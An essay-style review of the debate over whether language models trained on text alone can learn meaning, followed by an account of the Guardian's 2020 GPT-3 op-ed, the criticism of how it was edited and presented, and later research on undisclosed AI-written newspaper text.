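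*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) rejects their whole approach. According to the paper, conceptual role most naturally explains the meaning of logical words such as "and", but even an "and" produced by a language model has no meaning. This dispute is partly about which theory of meaning is right, and no test of a model's abilities can settle that.

### Whether words can refer without experience

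Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that a word refers to something because of the history connecting a community's use of the word to that thing. A speaker need not have met the thing or know anything true about it. In their example, ants crawling in the sand happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", but they have said nothing about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. When Luke, a student who has read one mistaken sentence about Peano, texts the same words, his message is about Peano, even though it is false because Kurt Gödel proved that arithmetic is incomplete.

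A model's training text has this kind of history, so when a model writes "Peano", the word may refer to Peano too. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model belongs to a language community in the way that reference requires. To belong, a model might need at least an implicit intention to use words as other people do, which the ants lack.

They ask whether a model's words are connected to the world, while Bender and Koller ask whether the model can learn that connection. O's messages could be about coconuts even if O had no idea what a coconut was. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) similarly grants that text alone doesn't give a system a speaker's intentions or perceptions, but denies that this settles whether the system's words refer, because ordinary text is more than uninterpreted marks.

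### How much information form contains

Michael questions how much premise 3 rules out. Suppose O learns from the messages how every colour word ranks from light to dark, from warm to cool and so on, without knowing what light or warm colours look like. It then swims ashore, and A shows it examples of light, dark, warm and cool colours. O can now use "lavender" correctly, although nobody has shown it anything lavender. Michael says O learned the word "partly underwater, and partly on land". In the conference's online chat, Bender accepted that a small "toe hold" of grounding, combined with the patterns in language, could in principle take a learner "a long ways". So premise 3 may be true, but the missing information could be quite small.

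Michael also doubts that a developer would have to teach a model about unit tests. A typical Java test begins with "assertEquals(f(x)," and then gives the expected value of f(x). To predict the next token, a model has to work out that value.

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, studied mathematically how much a learner could work out from such clues. Their imaginary learner can ask whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context, and always gets a true answer. In the simplest languages, an expression has the same value everywhere, as 2 + 6 does in arithmetic. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order and labels each expression with the position of the first string equal to it. Since 2 + 6 and 8 get the same label, the learner can tell that they are equal without knowing what either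 stands for.

This method can fail when values depend on context. In their counterexample, programs check whether a number n is less than a hidden number m, which may be infinite. Suppose the learner has checked values of n up to 100, and n was less than m every time. Then m could be 101 or infinite. Checking 101 would distinguish these two possibilities, but however many values the learner checks, a larger one could still reveal a difference.

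The theorem supports Bender and Koller, but only under strict conditions. Merrill and colleagues require the learner to be right in every case, and they say they have proved nothing about natural languages. They also point out that if n has an upper limit, the learner can find m by repeatedly halving the range. With a limit of one million, that takes about 20 questions.

### An experiment with a simulated robot

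In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) tested what a model learns from examples of programs and their results. They used Karel, a teaching language in which short programs steer a robot around a grid. They generated 500,000 random programs of six to ten instructions and put five examples of starting and finishing grids before each one, all written as tokens. They then trained a standard model with 350 million parameters to predict the next token in this text, which did not include the grids between the start and the finish.

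When given five new pairs of grids, the model wrote a program that worked for all of them in 92.4% of 10,000 tests. Jin and Rinard then trained small classifiers, called probes, on the model's internal activity while it wrote, to predict the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle.

A successful probe might have learned to interpret the instructions by itself, from a plain list of them stored in the model. To check this, Jin and Rinard changed what the instructions meant, recalculated where the robot would have gone and trained new probes on the same internal activity. If the model stored only a list, the new probes should have done about as well as the old ones. They did worse:

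| Probe | Real meanings | Left and right turns swapped | All meanings reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One-layer network | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two-layer network | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

This is evidence that the model represented something about what the instructions did. It also counts against Bender and Koller's view that a developer must equip a learner to interpret tests, because Jin and Rinard gave the model no such help. However, the gaps are small for the most powerful probe, which could do much of the interpreting itself.

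The experiment does not test the strict Java case, because every program came with examples of its results. It also provides little evidence about whether text alone can teach the meaning of a word like "coconut". Tokens can fully describe the robot's grid, so the model's text can include everything that its programs act on.

### Why current systems do not settle the strict claim

Developers now train many AI systems on images, people's ratings of answers and the results of running code, so these systems fall outside Bender and Koller's definition of a language model. If one of them recognises a coconut in a photo, it may have learned to do so from other photos. Even the mathematical results of late 2026 do not show what a model could learn from text alone.

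Both authors still defend the core of their argument. In her February 2026 lecture, Bender repeated that the only input to "GPT-3 et al" is form and said that "the meaning is not in the text". She and her co-authors had made a related point in 2021 with the phrase "stochastic parrot", which describes a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words according to probability, "without any reference to meaning". Bender later quoted this definition in *Stochastic Parrots*.

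In the lecture abstract *LLMs for language and reasoning*, Koller (2026) finds it hard not to be impressed by large language models but holds that their training cannot, in principle, lead to human-level language understanding. His example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI also trained on people's ratings, so the 2020 argument would need an extra step to cover it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

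### What evidence would count

Researchers could turn the photo test into a real experiment on the conceptual claim by training one model only on text and another only on images, then trying to match words to the things in the pictures without any labelled pairs. There is some reason to think this could work. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), Anders Søgaard, a computer scientist at the University of Copenhagen, argues that patterns of co-occurrence are stable across languages and across text and images. Success would be strong evidence against the claim that form cannot fix reference, though it would not show that the model could recover a speaker's intent.

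If the matching failed without labels but worked with a few, the conceptual claim would still hold, but only a little grounding would be missing. Piantadosi and Hill cite earlier results that suggest this: a model trained on text recovered much of the arrangement of colours, and a few grounded examples helped models match their concepts to the real ones. If a model needed labels for nearly every word, Bender and Koller's case would be much stronger.

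For the Java case, researchers could remove every unit test, sample output and explanatory comment from the training code, then ask the model to run new programs. Correct answers would count against Bender and Koller. If the model succeeded only after the researchers put the tests back, that would support their view that code alone lacks the information needed to learn what it means.

To test the prediction, people would need to hold long conversations with a text-only model, describing new inventions and emergencies and trying to expose it. They should put the same problems to people who know the subject only from reading, since someone who has never met a bear might also give bad advice. The prediction would gain support if the questioners kept identifying the model even as developers made it larger. If they couldn't tell the model from the readers, that would count against the prediction,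 but only if both sides had agreed beforehand how long the conversations should last. Otherwise, Bender and Koller could say that a longer conversation would have exposed the model.

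## The Guardian op-ed and the dispute over how it was presented

On 8 September 2020 the Guardian published an opinion piece headlined "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" The argument that followed was mostly about the newspaper, which critics said had misled readers about how much of the article was GPT-3's work, and therefore about how well GPT-3 could write. The Next Web's *The Guardian’s GPT-3-generated article is everything wrong with AI media hype* (2020), published the same day, was one of the harshest responses, but it deliberately did not criticise GPT-3.

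### How the Guardian made the article

Amana Fontanella-Khan, the opinion editor of Guardian US, got the idea for the op-ed from a bedtime story written by an AI system. Tobitt (2020) reports in *Guardian opinion editor was 'blown away' by AI-written comment piece* that Fontanella-Khan worked with Liam Porr, the Berkeley student who had passed off GPT-3's text as human writing on his blog.

Guardian staff and Porr set the op-ed's subject and position in a two-part prompt, which *How persuasive is AI-generated argumentation?* (Hinton and Wagemans, 2022) reprints in full. One part was an opening in the voice of an AI that cited Stephen Hawking's warning about the end of the human race and then promised, "Artificial Intelligence will not destroy humans. Believe me." The other part asked for an op-ed of about 500 words, in simple language, on why people have nothing to fear from AI. It also supplied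 the argument that self-driving cars will make roads safer because computers make fewer errors than people.

Porr generated eight essays from this prompt. The editors picked the parts they found most thought-provoking and joined them into a 17-paragraph article. In a note quoted by RMIT, a university in Melbourne, the editors said they also cut lines and paragraphs and rearranged some of them.

Hinton and Wagemans point out that the published article includes text written by the people who set the task rather than GPT-3. The promise that AI will not destroy humans appears in both the prompt and the article, yet Junkee's *‘The Guardian’ Published An Op-Ed By An AI* quotes it as GPT-3's own argument.

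The Guardian described the prompt, the eight essays and the splicing in a note below the article. The editors added that they could have run one of the essays whole, and that the piece had taken less time to edit than many op-eds by people. Hinton and Wagemans called both claims "very questionable". In a follow-up the next day, the Guardian explained that GPT-3 had ignored the word limit and produced random lists found on the internet. The Guardian also printed one of the eight essays in full, and Hinton and Wagemans thought this essay clearly could not have passed as a normal opinion piece.

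By 11 September, people had shared the article more than 46,000 times, and it had become one of the website's ten most-read pieces. It quickly drew over 1,000 comments, many about the headline.

### The case against the Guardian

The Next Web objected that the Guardian had put its explanation below the text and had not published the original essays, so readers could not tell whether GPT-3 or the editors deserved most of the credit. The science writer Martin Robbins compared the method to pasting together lines from dozens of spam emails and claiming the spammers had written Hamlet. Daniel Leufer, a fellow at Mozilla, called the article "an absolute joke". He would have liked to see the eight essays, and thought splicing them misinformed anyone who did not read the small print.

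There is some evidence for Leufer's worry. Junkee opened its article by describing the op-ed as "written entirely by an AI", though it later explained the editing. Laura Smith, deputy editor of California magazine, wrote the following year that the piece had left her wondering how a machine could write so well and how soon it would make her obsolete. Two examples can't show how many readers reacted this way, but both come from professional writers.

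The computer scientist Laura Nolan objected instead that it was irresponsible to print a machine-generated promise to come in peace without explaining that GPT-3 generates text and does not think. The philosopher Amanda Askell had pointed out in July that the opinions GPT-3 expressed depended on its prompt, so the op-ed was not evidence of what any AI system wanted.

The complaint about selection is easier to judge with numbers. One published essay out of eight is too few to work out how much of GPT-3's output was usable, so the figures here are invented. Suppose that each essay contains an attempt at the same passage, and that 30% of GPT-3's attempts are good. The chance that at least one of the eight is good is

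1 − 0.7^8 ≈ 0.94.

If a model wrote good passages 30% of the time, editors who took the best of eight versions of every passage would end up with an article that was about 94% good. If it wrote them 60% of the time, the article would be 99.9% good. Someone who read only the finished article could hardly tell these two models apart, although one writes good passages twice as often. The real effect was probably smaller, because the eight essays would not have matched passage by passage, and a model that starts an essay badly may well continue badly.

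### The editor's defence

Fontanella-Khan told Tobitt that the Guardian had followed its usual process, in which a writer sends a piece and the editors publish its best and most interesting arguments. She had considered running a single essay, but thought readers would miss everything in the others, and running all eight seemed like too much. She wanted people to see that GPT-3's writing was cheeky in some places and earnest in others. She thought the result was representative of what GPT-3 could produce at its best.

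She was right that heavy editing does not make a byline false. Robitzki, in *Major Newspaper Publishes Op-Ed Written by GPT-3*, also accepted that editing is a normal part of journalism, while warning that a respected newsroom could mislead the public by hyping GPT-3. But human columnists usually send in one draft, not eight. People also don't read a column to find out whether its writer can write a coherent page, yet many must have read this one for that reason, and the headline encouraged them to.

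The argument about variety also has a problem, because once the editors had mixed the essays, readers couldn't tell whether GPT-3 had changed its tone within an essay or only between essays. Some of the jumps in the article may be places where the editors joined two essays, which could have made GPT-3 look worse than it was.

Charlie Beckett, who ran a project on journalism and AI at the London School of Economics, liked the article more than most critics did. He called it "a reasonable piece of journalism" and a good example of how text generators work best with journalists in control. But he also counted "more human than robot errors". He disliked the cliché of the scary robot, found it odd that the Guardian didn't mention the human role until the end, and would have liked to see the raw text.

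### Whether readers could tell

Readers knew from the Guardian's headline that a machine was involved, so the op-ed could not show whether GPT-3 could pass for a person. Porr's blog seemed to show that it could. In July 2020 he wrote a headline and introduction for each post and had a doctoral student with access run them through GPT-3. He chose the best of several outputs and posted it under the name Adolos with very little editing. A post about overthinking reached the top of Hacker News, a discussion forum popular with programmers, and the blog received about 26,000 views. Porr (2020) ended the experiment on 3 August with a post in *Nothing but Words* called "What I would do with GPT-3 if I had no ethics".

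The hoax is weaker evidence than it appears from those numbers. TechTalks' *An AI-written blog highlights bad human judgment on GPT-3* (2020) examined the forum discussion, which had 71 comments in 22 threads. Commenters approved of the post's points in only one thread. In most of the others, they exchanged their own views and experiences of being unproductive. A view meant only that somebody had clicked on a headline, and Porr wrote the headlines himself. Several commenters guessed that GPT-3 was the author, and other users downvoted one of those comments. Porr also chose a subject that suited the model. According to Business Insider (2020), he picked self-help because GPT-3 was "not very good at being logical".

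OpenAI's researchers had run a much better test for their May 2020 paper on GPT-3. They gave GPT-3 the titles and subtitles of 25 articles from the news site newser.com and had it write a version of each, about 200 words long. A program selected the outputs, so nobody could keep only the good ones. About 80 people in the United States then judged whether a person or a machine had written each article they saw. Excluding "I don't know" answers, they were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. People who judged articles from a deliberately bad model were right 86% of the time, so the task was possible. In a second test, with 12 articles of about 500 words each, accuracy for GPT-3 was again 52%.

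These results are good evidence that GPT-3 could imitate a news report without an editor's help. They are less informative about op-eds, because a news report can be convincing without sustaining an argument. The judges also had almost no experience with machine-generated text, and later work suggests that experience matters a great deal. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked nine people to identify articles by newer models. The four who didn't use AI tools for writing flagged 57% of the AI articles, but also 52% of the human ones. The five frequent users did far better, and their majority vote was wrong on only one of 300 articles. Nine people is a small sample, but hardly anyone in 2020 had as much practice as those five.

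### Whether the argument was any good

Hinton and Wagemans found arguments in nine of the op-ed's 17 paragraphs. The rest contained unsupported claims, questions or text from the people who set the task. Two of the nine argued against the position GPT-3 had to defend, and two repeated points made elsewhere. For each of the other five, they asked a fixed series of questions about whether the argument was relevant and added anything, whether its premise was acceptable and supported the conclusion, and whether its wording was clear.

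The only one of the five arguments that passed was that AI is a servant of humans because it does only what humans program it to do. Hinton and Wagemans doubted that this would persuade anyone, because people have good reason to fear other people, including those who program machines. One of the failed arguments, that people need not worry because they have nothing to fear, was circular. Another was that robots should have rights because they are "just like us", which made it unclear whether the author was a robot or a human.

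One in five is a poor result, especially since editors had already chosen the best parts of eight essays. But the figure depends on how Hinton and Wagemans reconstructed the arguments. One paragraph of the op-ed expresses a hope that it will contribute to the debate about AI, then quotes an American reader who finds GPT-3's writing entertaining. They treated this as an appeal to the reader's authority and rejected it, although the quotation has nothing to do with the debate. They also did not apply the same questions to op-eds written by people. Without that comparison, it is hard to know how much of the weakness was peculiar to GPT-3 and how much is common in opinion writing.

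### Undisclosed AI text in newspapers since then

The Guardian credited GPT-3 in 2020 with work that people had partly done, whereas newspapers now often publish partly AI-written text under a person's name. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, used a detection program called Pangram to check about 186,500 articles published by 1,528 newspapers in summer 2025. Pangram flagged 9.1% of them as wholly or partly AI-generated. At the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, it flagged 4.56% of opinion pieces and 0.71% of news articles. The flagged opinion pieces were much more likely to be by guest contributors than by regular columnists.

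The researchers then read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that seven of the writers had disclosed using AI. They drew that sample from the wider set of newspapers, so it does not give a disclosure rate for the opinion pages of the three national papers.

Pangram seems to wrongly flag few articles. It flagged only five of 5,029 opinion pieces published before December 2022, when ChatGPT was new. However, the team included Pangram's developers, and a flag does not show how the writer used AI. Pangram classed 86.5% of the flagged opinion pieces as a mixture of human and AI writing, and in some of these the writer may have used AI only to polish a few paragraphs.

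The Guardian now has rules on AI-generated text. An earlier version, quoted in MediaPost's *'The Guardian' Updates Its Editorial Code*, banned such text from published journalism except in exceptional cases, which required a senior editor's approval and disclosure to readers on the article itself. Under the policy described in *The Guardian updates its AI policies around training, trust and in-house tools*, all staff must take AI training, and the newspaper will footnote any significant use of generative AI. Beckett and The Next Web had complained in 2020 that the op-ed's explanation came at the end, and a footnote would also appear there.

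The Guardian also has a commercial relationship with OpenAI, which made GPT-3. In February 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that ChatGPT would offer attributed summaries of Guardian journalism and that the Guardian would introduce ChatGPT Enterprise across its business. Press Gazette reported that the Guardian receives payment for the use of its journalism. The agreement came more than four years after the op-ed, so it does not explain why the Guardian ran it. But if the newspaper published a similar piece today, readers would need to know about the agreement.

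### What a publisher would need to disclose

How much a publisher should disclose depends on the purpose of the piece. An accurate headline and a sentence at the top about the editing would have been enough if the Guardian only wanted to start a debate about AI. But to learn what GPT-3 could do, readers also needed to see what it had written before anyone improved it.

That would have required the Guardian to publish the full prompt, the model's settings and every output, including any that Porr had discarded before settling on eight. It could also have marked which essay each passage came from. The website could have linked to all eight essays, though Fontanella-Khan's worry that eight would be too much makes sense for a printed page. A simpler option would have been to pick one essay at random and print it unedited. Readers would have seen less of GPT-3's range, but they could have judged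 the essay without guessing what the editors had done.

A short label gives much less information. The article about the Guardian's new policy ends with a notice that an AI assistant drafted it and a human edited it. The notice is accurate, but it leaves out how many drafts the assistant produced and how much the human changed.

Publishers may have a commercial reason to prefer short labels. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) gave 40 people short news articles with no notice about AI, a one-line notice or a detailed one. Trust and willingness to subscribe fell only with the detailed notice, yet about two-thirds of participants preferred it. Most of those who preferred one line wanted the option to see more. The Guardian could have satisfied both groups with one accurate sentence above the article and a link to the prompt and the essays.

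Prajod and colleagues measured how much people trusted the news, not how accurately they understood the AI tool. Researchers could test that understanding for the op-ed by showing people the piece with different notices, asking them to predict the quality of a typical unedited essay, and comparing their predictions with independent ratings of all eight essays. A notice would be adequate if its readers predicted those ratings about as well as people who had read the essays themselves.
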